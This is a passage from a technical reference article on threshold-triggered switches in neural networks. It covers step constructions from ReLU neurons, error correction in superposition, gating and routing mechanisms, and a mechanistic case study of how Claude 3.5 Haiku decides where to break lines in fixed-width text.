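# Threshold-Triggered Switches Between Computations in Neural Networks

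## What a threshold-triggered switch is

A threshold-triggered switch is a part of a trained neural network that works like an if-then rule. When some property of the input passes a certain value, a different computation produces the output. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied a likely example in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model continues text with a fixed line width, it writes the next word if the word fits on the line and a line break if it doesn't.

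Four terms describe how a threshold-triggered switch works. The *input property* is a quantity that varies from one input to the next. In line breaking, it is the space left on the line minus the length of the next word. The *detector* is a component inside the network whose value depends on whether the property has passed the *threshold*, which is zero in line breaking. A *link* runs from the detector to later components, and the *downstream computation* is the part of their work that depends on the detector. The switch itself consists of the detector and the link. A component that tracks the change of computation without causing it is only an *indicator*, and removing it would leave the computation unchanged.

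Networks compute with continuous numbers, so a detector need not jump at one exact value of the input property. It usually has a *transition zone*, a range of values over which it is only partly on. If the response has no narrow transition zone and grows in proportion to the property, it is *graded*, and the term "threshold" does not apply.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the cases studied so far come from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, set out the standard vocabulary. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers at each token position. This vector is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds to it:

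$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the layer's attention output has gone in.

The attention term is the sum of several *attention heads*, which move information between positions. Each head gives a weight to the current position and every earlier one, and adds a weighted mix of what it reads there. The other term is the *feed-forward layer*, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which treats each position separately and computes

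$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 .$$

Each *neuron* uses one row of $W_1$ to take a weighted sum of the stream, adds its own constant from $b_1$, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, called the *activation function*. ReLU, a simple activation function, outputs zero if the result is negative and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The neuron's output is then multiplied by the matching column of $W_2$ and added to the stream. A single ReLU neuron therefore acts partly like a switch, because it adds nothing when the weighted sum is below a threshold. Its output has no upper limit, though, so producing a flat "on" level takes more than one ReLU neuron.

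After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one *logit* for each token in its vocabulary. A logit is the score of a possible next token before the model turns scores into probabilities.

A standard transformer runs all of these components on every input, whereas an ordinary computer program can skip a branch. Saying that a different computation produces the output means that different components affect the logits, while the others contribute almost nothing or something that does not matter for the choice at hand.

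### Finding components and testing them

Single neurons are awkward units to study because many respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an early study of image-recognition networks, described a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore often work with *features*, directions in a network's activations that represent a recognisable property. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant. A definition without this requirement is more useful for studying switches, because researchers still have to find out whether a candidate detector causes anything.

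Most features in the recent literature come from *sparse autoencoders* and *transcoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct the activations at one place in a model from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. A transcoder also uses a few directions at a time from a large dictionary, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, so its features describe a step of computation and not only the contents of one vector.

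Both give approximations, and Barez and colleagues list several ways in which sparse autoencoders fail. Retraining one on the same data with a different random seed often reproduces fewer than half of its features. A general feature can also fail to activate on inputs that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may be inactive on the token "short" because a separate feature for "short" is active instead. Someone looking for a detector could easily mistake such a gap for a threshold.

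A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. High accuracy shows only that the activations contain the information, which later layers may never use.

To learn what the network does use, researchers have to interfere with it. *Ablation* replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or some other reference value, to see what depends on it. *Activation patching* takes the replacement from another run of the model, usually on an input that differs in one chosen respect. The same formula covers both:

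$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

$M$ is a measure of the output, such as the difference between two logits, and the second term is the same measure after replacing the values of the components $S$ with $\tilde h_S$. A large $s_S$ means the output depended on $S$.

The choice of $S$ matters because a detector can be a group of components, and testing them one at a time may miss it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) patches attention heads individually to find which ones carry the signal from a three-word trigger. No head contributed more than 5%; the signal came from many heads across layers 3 to 7.

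### Three working criteria

The literature has no agreed definition of a switch. The criteria below are working ones, fixed for the purposes of this reference:

1. As the input property varies, the detector's value stays near one of two levels, with only a narrow transition zone between them.
2. Changing the detector alone, with the input held fixed, changes the output as the if-then rule predicts.
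3. Different components matter on the two sides of the threshold, and not merely the same components to different degrees.

The first criterion applies to the detector, not the output, because an abrupt change in the text is weak evidence of an abrupt change inside the model. A model that always picks the token with the highest logit will flip from one token to another at a single point, even when the two logits change smoothly.

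A paper may call a unit a detector even if its response is graded, so the name doesn't show that the unit is a threshold-triggered switch. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in the image network InceptionV1. There is very good evidence that these units respond to curves, including tests on synthetic images, a curve-detecting algorithm that can be read from the weights, and a version with every weight set by hand that closely mimics the original. But the units respond moderately to imperfect curves, and as an image rotates, they gradually stop responding while units tuned to the next orientation take over.

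Criterion 2 distinguishes a switch from an indicator. It should be tested in both directions. Forcing the detector on when the input would leave it off should start the second computation, and forcing it off should restore the first. A null result is hard to interpret because networks often hold the same information in several places, so a backup route can preserve the behaviour after an ablation.

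Positive results also need careful interpretation. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports experiments that push a feature's strength to extremes. With one feature, tied to metaphysical questions, the rate of the behaviour under study fell to 1.4% at the highest setting. But the intervention had broken the model, as 88.9% of the outputs were word loops or jumbled tokens. The criterion therefore requires the specific change that the rule predicts.

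The third criterion is the hardest to meet. The components whose removal alters the output on one side of the threshold should be largely different from those whose removal alters it on the other. A detector that takes only two values and affects the output still fails this criterion if it only doubles the contribution of one later component. This criterion is also the most open to dispute, because "largely" is vague and because the usual methods keep only components whose effect exceeds some cutoff. A component whose effect falls from just above the cutoff to just below it will seem to have dropped out, even though its effect has hardly changed.

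A case can meet some of these criteria and fail others. A neuron with two distinct levels meets only the first if no later component uses its output. A direction that shifts the model's output in proportion to its strength may meet the second easily but fail the first.

### How others use the words

Published work uses "switch", "gate" and "routing" more loosely than this report does, and in several senses. Designers of network architectures use "gate" for a multiplier. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two designs for regulating attention heads. In Mixture of Attention Heads, a router picks which heads contribute for each token, and a suitable implementation can skip running the rest. Gated Attention instead rescales the same heads continuously, multiplying each head's output by a number between zero and one that depends on the input. It would resemble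 a switch only if training happened to push those numbers towards zero or one. Engineers built both mechanisms into the network, whereas this report is about switches that training produced without anyone designing them.

Interpretability researchers tend to name components after their causal effects. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and either added a vector to the activations at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". In each of three models, the team found sets of 32 middle-layer attention heads that they call gate heads. Copying these heads' outputs from an altered run into an unaltered one made the model report a position more often, and copying them the other way made it answer "none" more often. One or two "router heads" in a later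 layer helped select which position the model named.

This is good evidence of the kind the second criterion requires, although the team selected a separate set of heads for each direction of the test. It is not evidence for the first criterion. The gate heads responded more strongly to some added vectors than to others, which suggests a graded response, and the definition did not require a two-valued one.

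*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* uses "mode switch" in yet another sense, for a change in the style of a model's answers when experimenters adjust the strength of a feature. In Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model from Google, one feature accompanies disclaimers such as a reminder that the model is an AI. With no intervention, 97.2% of answers to a set of introspective prompts contained a disclaimer, and 5.6% used a collective "we". At a strength of −200, 61.1% contained a disclaimer, and all of them used a collective "we". The experimenters set this strength by hand, and no property of the input crossed a threshold, so the result leaves open whether the model ever makes this change by itself.

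*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) comes closest to meeting the first criterion. It describes a "binary routing switch" in the older model GPT-2 Small, made up of seven neurons that are on by default and one "exception handler", which are 93–98% mutually exclusive. Mutual exclusion shows that the neurons take opposite states, but testing whether those states decide what the model computes requires intervening on the neurons.

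### Switching between inputs and sudden change in training

A threshold-triggered switch is different from a *phase transition*, the usual name for what happens when a model's performance on some task improves abruptly during training after a long flat stretch. Phase transitions happen as training changes the weights, whereas a change in the input triggers a switch in a trained network whose weights stay fixed.

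Induction heads, a well-studied type of attention head, form suddenly during training and then apply a conditional rule across inputs. If the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head raises the logit of the token that followed it there. According to Barez and colleagues, the heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training in the models that Olsson and colleagues examined in 2022. This sudden formation doesn't establish whether a finished head responds to its input in an all-or-nothing way.

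A sudden jump in performance during training can come from gradual changes inside the network. In *grokking*, a small network learns its training examples early, stays near chance on new ones for a long time, and then improves sharply, although the circuit responsible has been growing gradually throughout. In some controlled settings, many attention heads gradually acquire induction-like behaviour, and only their combined effect looks sudden. Some jumps result from the choice of metric, since the share of exactly correct answers can rise suddenly while the probability of the correct answer rises steadily. Other jumps persist when researchers use continuous measures.

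## How smooth units produce a step and select a computation

The output of a single ReLU neuron has no upper limit, but subtracting the output of a second one with a slightly higher threshold gives a step with two flat levels:

$$s(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(k(t-\theta)+\tfrac12\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(k(t-\theta)-\tfrac12\big)$$

Here $t$ is the input property, $\theta$ is the threshold and $k$ sets the steepness. Below $\theta - 1/(2k)$, both neurons output zero, so $s$ is 0. Between $\theta - 1/(2k)$ and $\theta + 1/(2k)$, a transition zone of width $1/k$, only one neuron is active and $s$ rises linearly from 0 to 1. Above that zone, both outputs grow at the same rate, so their difference $s$ stays at 1. A single feed-forward layer can implement the step. The input weights and biases of the two neurons encode $k$ and $\theta$, and output weights of +1 and −1 do the subtraction.

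Larger weights narrow the zone, but no finite weights remove it. A ReLU network has some maximum slope $K$, so two inputs whose outputs differ by 1 must lie at least $1/K$ apart. The two-ReLU step has slope $k$ and a zone of width $1/k$, the minimum for that slope.

This limit matters most when inputs can be arbitrarily close to the threshold. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) considers a square of inputs with two features, one on when $x_1 > 0$ and the other on when $x_2 > 0$. Some inputs with both features on are arbitrarily close to inputs with one of them off, so no layer can put the two groups at levels a fixed distance apart. The paper's conclusion that no layer can separate the groups at all is too strong for this example, because the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is positive exactly when both features are on, and three ReLU neurons can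 compute it. But a clean two-level detector still needs inputs that leave a gap around the threshold. Text often has such a gap because quantities such as the number of characters left on a line are whole numbers.

Many language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. GPT-2 uses GELU. Balogh notes that GELU outputs nearly zero for strongly negative inputs and nearly the input itself for strongly positive ones. Two GELU neurons can therefore produce nearly the same step as two ReLU neurons, but with rounded corners and levels that are not perfectly flat.

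### Removing noise

Suppose an earlier layer supplies a value that should be 0 or 1 but carries some error. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 5$, the transition zone runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Inputs below it give exactly 0 and inputs above it give exactly 1, so the step removes errors of up to 0.4. More generally, a step centred on 0.5 removes errors of up to $\tfrac12 - 1/(2k)$ for $k > 1$.

Somewhat larger errors take several steps to disappear. An input of 0.49 gives 0.45, a second identical step turns that into 0.25, and a third gives 0. Repeating the step sends every starting value except exactly 0.5 to either 0 or 1. If the noise has pushed a value past 0.5, the result is exactly 0 or 1 but wrong, and later layers receive nothing that distinguishes it from a correct value.

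A single ReLU neuron can't remove small errors around both 0 and 1. *Rotations in Superposition*, a report on hand-built networks, gives the example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$, which maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. It removes small errors around 0 but doubles them around 1. If every layer applies this function, a value of 0.99 becomes 0.98, then 0.96, and reaches 0 by the seventh layer.

Networks need some such protection if they use *superposition*, representing more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Hänni and colleagues worked out how a network could compute with features stored this way, including how it could find the logical AND of every pair among $m$ yes-or-no features. A single neuron can compute one AND, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, so the obvious solution uses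 one neuron per pair, or $m(m-1)/2$ in total. If only a few features are on at a time, about $m^{2/3}$ neurons are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and activates when at least two of them are on. The average over all neurons connected to a given pair is that pair's AND, plus a small error caused by other features.

The error does little harm in a single layer, but it can grow exponentially in a deep network. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with error-correction layers. Each error-correction layer is built from the two-ReLU step with $k = 3$ and $\theta = 0.5$, which removes errors below a third. Several active features may write +1 or −1 to the same neuron, so the construction adds steps into a staircase that rounds each value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. With these layers, a network of width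 $d$ can simulate very deep logical circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$, using twice as many layers as the circuit has. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep few features active throughout.

In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) consider $T$ small circuits, each $d$ neurons wide, that share a network only $D$ neurons wide. An inactive circuit's weights are still present, so noise that enters it can spread to the active circuits. Unless that noise is suppressed, errors can grow by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{Td/D}$ at each layer, which is above 1 whenever the circuits together need more neurons than the network has. The construction therefore requires each circuit to have a threshold, so that an inactive circuit outputs exactly zero when it receives a small amount of noise.

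*Rotations in Superposition* tested this idea by packing 557 circuits, each four neurons wide, into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector if its on/off indicator was 1. At every layer, a two-ReLU step with $k = 2$ removed errors of up to 0.25 from the indicator. On average, the circuits did better than guessing for the first three of five rotations. When errors passed the 0.25 limit, they activated neurons that should have been off. Those neurons added noise that activated still more neurons, and the errors grew faster than the theory had predicted. The paper calls this cascade a "seizure".

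People designed the weights in all of these networks. Whether training finds similar solutions has been only partly answered so far. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) analyzed a small trained network and found a code that resembles the sparse random code of Hänni and colleagues. The match is inexact because the trained network computes continuous values rather than logical ANDs. The paper also leaves open whether error-correction layers would appear in deeper networks.

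The evidence in language models is indirect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, reasoned that error correction should preserve features and remove everything else. A model should then be more sensitive to a change along one feature direction than to an equally large change split between two. They rotated the residual stream at an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how far they could rotate it before activations near the end of the model changed markedly. They summarised the results with an exponent $p$. If $p$ is 2, only the overall size of the change matters, and if it is higher, a change along one direction has more effect than an equally large change split between two. Across six models, $p$ was about 2.3 for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and about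 2 for random directions.

The difference is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture must go about 5% further than either direction alone, measured by the sine of the rotation angle. Sharp, independent thresholds on each direction would make it 41%. Part of the shortfall may come from imprecise directions. In a toy model with known features, the exponent fell towards 2 as the tested directions moved away from the true ones. The result supports some feature-specific noise suppression in language models, but it doesn't identify the neurons responsible or show that they form steps.

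### Selecting between two computations

A clean value of $s$ can select a computation only through a link that passes one result and blocks another. Let $f$ and $g$ be the results of two computations that the network runs in parallel. The network should use $f$ when $s = 0$ and $g$ when $s = 1$.

One kind of link is suppression by a large bias. If $f$ and $g$ always lie between 0 and some number $M$, the network can compute

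$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f - Ms) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(g - M(1-s)\big).$$

At $s = 0$, the full $-M$ is added to the weighted sum for $g$ and holds its neuron at zero, while $f$ passes unchanged. At $s = 1$, the reverse happens. An ordinary feed-forward layer can do this because $s is one more input to each weighted sum. The same detector can also suppress a group of neurons at once by adding to the residual stream a vector that lowers all their weighted sums.

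The circuits in *Rotations in Superposition* use a variant that works for negative numbers. Each coordinate $r$ of the rotated vector lies between −1 and 1. For each one, the circuits compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(r + 2\alpha - 1) - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the on/off indicator. The result is $r$ when $\alpha = 1$ and 0 when $\alpha = 0$.

A switch $s$ can also select between computations $f$ and $g$ by multiplication, as $(1-s)f + sg$. Some feed-forward layers can multiply directly because they contain *gated linear units*. These compute two weighted sums of the residual stream, pass one through a nonlinear function and multiply the result by the other. If the nonlinear function is the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the multiplier stays between 0 and 1, and a second unit that negates the sum inside the curve supplies $1-s$. Other versions don't confine the multiplier to that range, so their units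 can amplify a signal or reverse its sign as well as block it.

*Dopamine* (Ghasemlou, 2026) describes the logistic gate $1/(1+e^{-a(z-\tau)})$, which has an adjustable threshold $\tau$ and sharpness $a$ and takes a neuron's weighted sum $z$ as input. The gate goes from 0.02 to 0.98 over a range of about $8/a$, and it approaches a hard step as $a$ grows. Training doesn't necessarily make use of this ability to switch. In a small experiment on rotated handwritten digits, tuning only the thresholds left accuracy at 83.3%, the same as with no tuning, while tuning only the strength of each neuron's output raised it to 84.9%.

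Attention can also select. If a head attends to just two positions, and one has a score higher than the other by $\Delta$, the weight on the higher-scoring position is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

This is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.98 at $\Delta = 4$. When one position supplies $f$ and the other $g$, the multiplication formula gives the head's output, with the attention weight on $g$ replacing $s$. A detector can control the choice by changing the scores, but it needs a larger margin when there are many positions. If 1,000 other positions all score 4 lower than the chosen one, the weight on the chosen position is only about 0.05, and raising it to 0.98 takes a margin of about 11.

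All of these links give the right answer when the detector is fully on or fully off. They differ in between, as a worked case shows. Take $f = 3$, $g = 5$ and $M = 10$:

| Detector value $s$ | Suppression | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

Under multiplication, the output moves smoothly from one result to the other, blending the two halfway. Under suppression, $f$ stops contributing by $s = 0.3$ and $g$ starts only after $s$ passes 0.5, so neither contributes in between. This gap depends on $M$. With $M = 5$, the two computations overlap and the output at $s = 0.5$ is 3. But $M$ has to be at least as large as the largest values $f$ and $g$ ever take, so both may be far below it on a typical input, which makes a gap likely.

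If a detector is on for half of all inputs, ablating it by replacing its value with its average sets it to 0.5, a value it may almost never take on real inputs. In a network with suppression links, this would suppress both computations, so the detector would seem necessary for both. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 is a much clearer test.

### Why a change of region is not yet a switch

There is a sense in which every ReLU network switches between computations all the time. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, showed that for any given input, the output of such a network is an *affine* function of that input, meaning that the network multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. This is because, once the on/off states of all the neurons are fixed, only multiplication by constants and addition remain. *Deep Autoencoders* (2020) writes the whole network as

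$$f(x) = \sum_{\omega} \mathbf{1}\{x \in \omega\}\,(A_\omega x + B_\omega).$$

The sum runs over the regions $\omega$ into which the network divides its input space. The term $\mathbf{1}\{x \in \omega\}$ is 1 for the region that contains $x$ and 0 for all others, so exactly one matrix $A_\omega$ and one vector $B_\omega$ apply to each input.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) labels each region with a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, though some strings don't correspond to any region.

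The formula looks like a long list of if-then rules, but crossing from one region into the next usually changes very little. Normally a single neuron turns on or off, and at the boundary its output is zero, so the network's output doesn't jump. In a network with one hidden layer, the matrices on the two sides differ only by

$$A_{\text{on}} - A_{\text{off}} = v\,w^{\top},$$

where $w$ holds the neuron's input weights and $v$ its output weights. Everything that the other neurons contribute carries on as before. A network that approximates the curve $x^2$ with 100 straight pieces has 100 regions and 100 different affine maps, yet its response to $x$ is graded throughout.

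For this reason Black and colleagues expect neighbouring regions to have similar maps and similar meanings. In their example, scaling up an image classifier's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar pushes some later neurons across their thresholds, and the label changes to cheetah, another big cat.

Even the two-ReLU step has two boundaries and three regions, and an input that has crossed only one boundary is still on the slope between the levels. A switch needs several boundaries close together along the input property, and together they must replace most of the components that matter. Black and colleagues report that region boundaries are denser where the meaning of the input changes, which could help researchers find candidate switches. But density alone can't show that a switch exists, because all neurons count equally towards it, including those with almost no effect on the output.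 Balogh also points out that the affine description holds whether the regions amount to gradual variation or to real decisions.

The description is also only approximate for most language models. GELU, the logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent are curved, so they have no exactly affine regions. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which no affine map can do.

### Components that really jump

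Some networks do contain discontinuous parts. The most important are in *mixture-of-experts* models, which replace a feed-forward layer with many separate ones, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and in the usual design only the $k$ highest-scoring experts run ($k$ here is a number of experts, not a steepness). The scores change continuously with the input, but the selection changes abruptly. Suppose that $k = 1$, that there are two experts, which would output 3 and 5, and that the layer multiplies the chosen expert's output by the router's probability for it. When the two are tied at a probability of 0.5, a tiny change in the input can switch the selection, and the output then jumps from 1.5 to 2.5 with no transition zone.

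A router of this kind meets the criterion of a two-valued detector by design, and changing its choice changes which weights the model uses. But it may not meet the criterion that different computations matter on the two sides, because two experts with separate weights may have learned nearly the same function, at least for tokens close to the boundary between them. To check this, researchers have to compare what the experts do.

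*JumpReLU* is a discontinuous activation function. It outputs zero up to a threshold $\varepsilon$ and leaves larger inputs unchanged:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\varepsilon(x) = \begin{cases} x & x > \varepsilon \\ 0 & x \le \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

At the threshold the output jumps from 0 to $\varepsilon$, and above it the output increases with the input, with no fixed upper level. The function is used mainly in sparse autoencoders. Hänni and colleagues, who call it ProLU, argue that it suits features in superposition because it discards small interference without shrinking real signals. They cite early evidence that autoencoders with this function outperform those with ReLU.

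The autoencoder's threshold is part of the measuring tool rather than the model, so it can make a smooth change in the model look like a switch. If a feature has a threshold of $\varepsilon = 2$ and the underlying signal rises smoothly from 1.9 to 2.1, the feature's reported value jumps from 0 to 2.1. Researchers can check whether the model itself has a step by looking at the signal before the autoencoder applies its threshold.

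### Switches that keep their state

The components described so far respond only to their current input, so the detector turns on when the input property rises past the threshold and turns off at the same value when it falls back. *Recurrent* networks feed their own state back in at every time step, so they can turn on and off at different values.

The two-ReLU step is enough to show how. Let the state be $x_{n+1} = s(x_n + u)$, where $u$ is an outside input and $s$ again has $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 5$. With $u = 0$, a state near 0 goes to 0 and a state near 1 goes to 1, for the same reason that repeated steps remove noise. A system with two stable states like this is *bistable*. If $u$ rises slowly from zero, the state stays at 0 until $u$ passes 0.4 and then climbs to 1. When $u$ returns to zero, the state stays at 1 until $u$ falls below −0.4. Engineers call such a switch a latch. The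 dependence on history, with different thresholds for turning on and turning off, is *hysteresis*. It requires $k$ to be greater than 1. If $k$ is less than 1, each pass through the loop shrinks the distance from the midpoint, and with no outside input the state settles at 0.5 wherever it started.

Trained networks learn to do this when a task calls for memory. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, trained a recurrent network on a flip-flop task with three input channels. Each channel carried occasional brief pulses, positive or negative, and the matching output had to keep showing the sign of the most recent pulse. The trained network had a stable state for each of the eight possible combinations of output signs. Between the stable states were saddle points, which attract the network's state from most directions but repel it along at least one. A pulse strong enough to carry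 the state past a saddle point sent it to a new stable state, and after a weaker pulse it returned to where it had been.

A standard transformer has no such loop within a single pass, so its detectors can't latch for a fixed text. It can still show something similar while it generates text, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. For instance, once it has begun a refusal or changed language, the text it has already written may keep it refusing or using that language even if the original trigger would no longer be strong enough. Researchers can distinguish this effect from a property of the detector by holding the preceding text fixed and varying only the input property. Without hysteresis from the text, the threshold will be the same whether they raise or lower the property.

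## Turning a quantity into a yes-or-no decision: line breaking

Line breaking is a convenient case for studying thresholds because the input property is a whole number that researchers can calculate exactly. A language model doesn't receive this number. Its input is a list of token identifiers, without each token's character count or the line width. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

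One of their prompts has a line width of 50 characters and stops in its third line after "element with atomic number 13, also called". Those 42 characters leave room for 8 more. The next word, "aluminum", takes 9 with the space before it, so the correct continuation is a line break. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which takes 4 and fits. The input property, space left minus the length of the next word and its preceding space, is −1 in the first version and 4 in the second.

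The line width could be anything from 49 to 52 characters, because the first line of the prompt has 49 and the next word would have brought it to 53. At 52, "aluminum" would fit even with a full stop after it, so some doubt about the line break is reasonable. Haiku gave the break a probability of 0.79.

### From token lengths to a character count

Counting starts from the token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before the first layer. These vectors vary systematically with the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers then turn the lengths into a running count.

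A head outputs a weighted average of what it reads, so it can't add up token lengths. Instead, it uses the previous line break as a default target, giving it all its attention for the first few tokens of a line and then spreading its attention over recent tokens. The attention remaining on the line break therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains. The head's output corresponds to that number times an average token length of about four characters, corrected if the tokens it reads are longer or shorter than average.

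One first-layer head, for example, attends to the line break for about four tokens while writing a count of 5 to 20 characters. Once its attention has left the line break completely, it writes a count of about 40, adjusted for token lengths. Other heads stop attending to the line break earlier or later, and the sum of the heads' outputs is much more accurate than any single output. Five first-layer heads together account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%.

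The resulting count lies on a curve in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150, and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. In those dimensions, the averages follow a twisting path, with neighbouring counts close together. The path is covered by ten features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that is trained on several layers at once. Each feature is active over its own range of counts, and the ranges overlap, have soft edges and get wider as the count rises. On the word "called", at 42 characters, two features were active, one for roughly 35 to 55 characters and one for roughly 45 to 65.

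Storing the count along a bent path in a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable. A straight line would be simpler, but neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the vectors at the far end were enormous. Giving every count its own dimension would use 150 dimensions. Later layers can also rotate the bent path, which is essential for finding the end of a line of text.

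The count is still imprecise at this stage. Classifiers that read it after the second layer were typically off by 5 characters, which is the difference in length between "tin" and "aluminum" in the example. The representation becomes more precise over the next few layers.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of earlier lines at the line-break tokens, on a curve much like the one for the character count. Attention heads compare the count with this width. A head computes a *query* vector at the current position and a *key* vector at every position it can read, and the inner product of a query and a key determines how much attention that position gets. In the heads that Gurnee and colleagues call *boundary heads*, the query carries the character count and the key carries the line width. The head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each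 count lines up with a slightly larger width.

If both curves were simple circles, the score would be

$$q_i \cdot k_w = \cos\big(\alpha\,(w - i - \varepsilon)\big),$$

where $i$ is the count, $w$ is the width, $\alpha$ is the angle per character and $\varepsilon$ is the head's offset. The score is highest when $w - i = \varepsilon$, whatever the width. A head with an offset of 8 would respond most strongly in the example, where 50 − 42 = 8, and just as strongly at a count of 72 in text with a width of 80. This wouldn't work if the model stored each quantity as a position along a single line. The inner product would then multiply count by width, and the result would keep growing with no peak near the margin.

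The real curves are more complicated than circles, but the measurements fit this account. The vectors for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the head's weights act on them, and close to 1 at the head's offset afterwards. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such alignment.

One boundary head can't determine the number of characters remaining on its own, because its response rises and falls around its offset. The output of one head was nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model resolves this by using several heads with different offsets. In a group of three, one head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, another's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs traces an evenly spaced curve in about two dimensions, from which later layers can read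 the number of characters remaining.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, some features respond to the approaching margin regardless of which word comes next. By about 90% of the way through, the residual stream also contains the length of the likely next word. The two quantities occupy nearly perpendicular directions, so each combination of them is a distinct point, and a single flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. If they lay along the same direction, the stream would add them into one total, and a total of 12 could mean 8 characters left and a word of 4, which fits, or 4 characters left and a word of 8, which doesn't.

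Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to averaged activations and tested it on real text. Given one position followed by a line break and one that wasn't, the boundary ranked them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the word rather than the space left on the line, since the model may predict a different next word from the one in the text.

Late features then act on the comparison. A *break predictor* activates when the likely next word is longer than the space left. In the "aluminum" prompt, its two strongest inputs were a feature that promotes "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching margin. The predictor raised the logit of the line break and lowered that of "aluminum". *Break suppressors* activate when the next word barely fits and lower the logit of the line break.

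The decision seems to depend mainly on the single most likely word. A more thorough mechanism would shift the probability of every word that is too long to fit onto the line break and leave the probabilities of shorter words unchanged. Haiku doesn't appear to do this, since its predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from its predictions for the same text without line breaks.

### Interfering with the estimates

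Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the count by setting the count's main dimensions to zero at one early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. Setting the same number of random dimensions to zero had no comparable effect.

They also replaced the count with a different one while leaving the text alone. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, they changed each activation $a$ to

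$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c ,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$. A count of 30, for instance, would leave 20 characters, plenty for "aluminum". They made the change at the last two tokens in three early layers, keeping the two counts consistent with each other. Restricting it to the six count dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same two kinds of experiment worked on the two dimensions that hold the characters remaining.

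A third test inserted text that should disrupt the counting heads. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to "@@" instead in git diffs, a format for listing changes to code that uses "@@" as a delimiter. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately. The few that lowered it a lot were mostly code or delimiters, and strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to have a larger effect. This is useful evidence because the team predicted the failure from the mechanism before observing it.

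### How far line breaking meets the criteria

Most of the process is graded, as the two versions of the example show:

| Stage | "tin" | "aluminum" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 42 | 42 | Gradual, over overlapping features |
| Characters remaining | 8 | 8 | Gradual, over overlapping heads |
| Length of next word with space | 4 | 9 | Gradual |
| Break predictor | off | on | Nearly two-valued |

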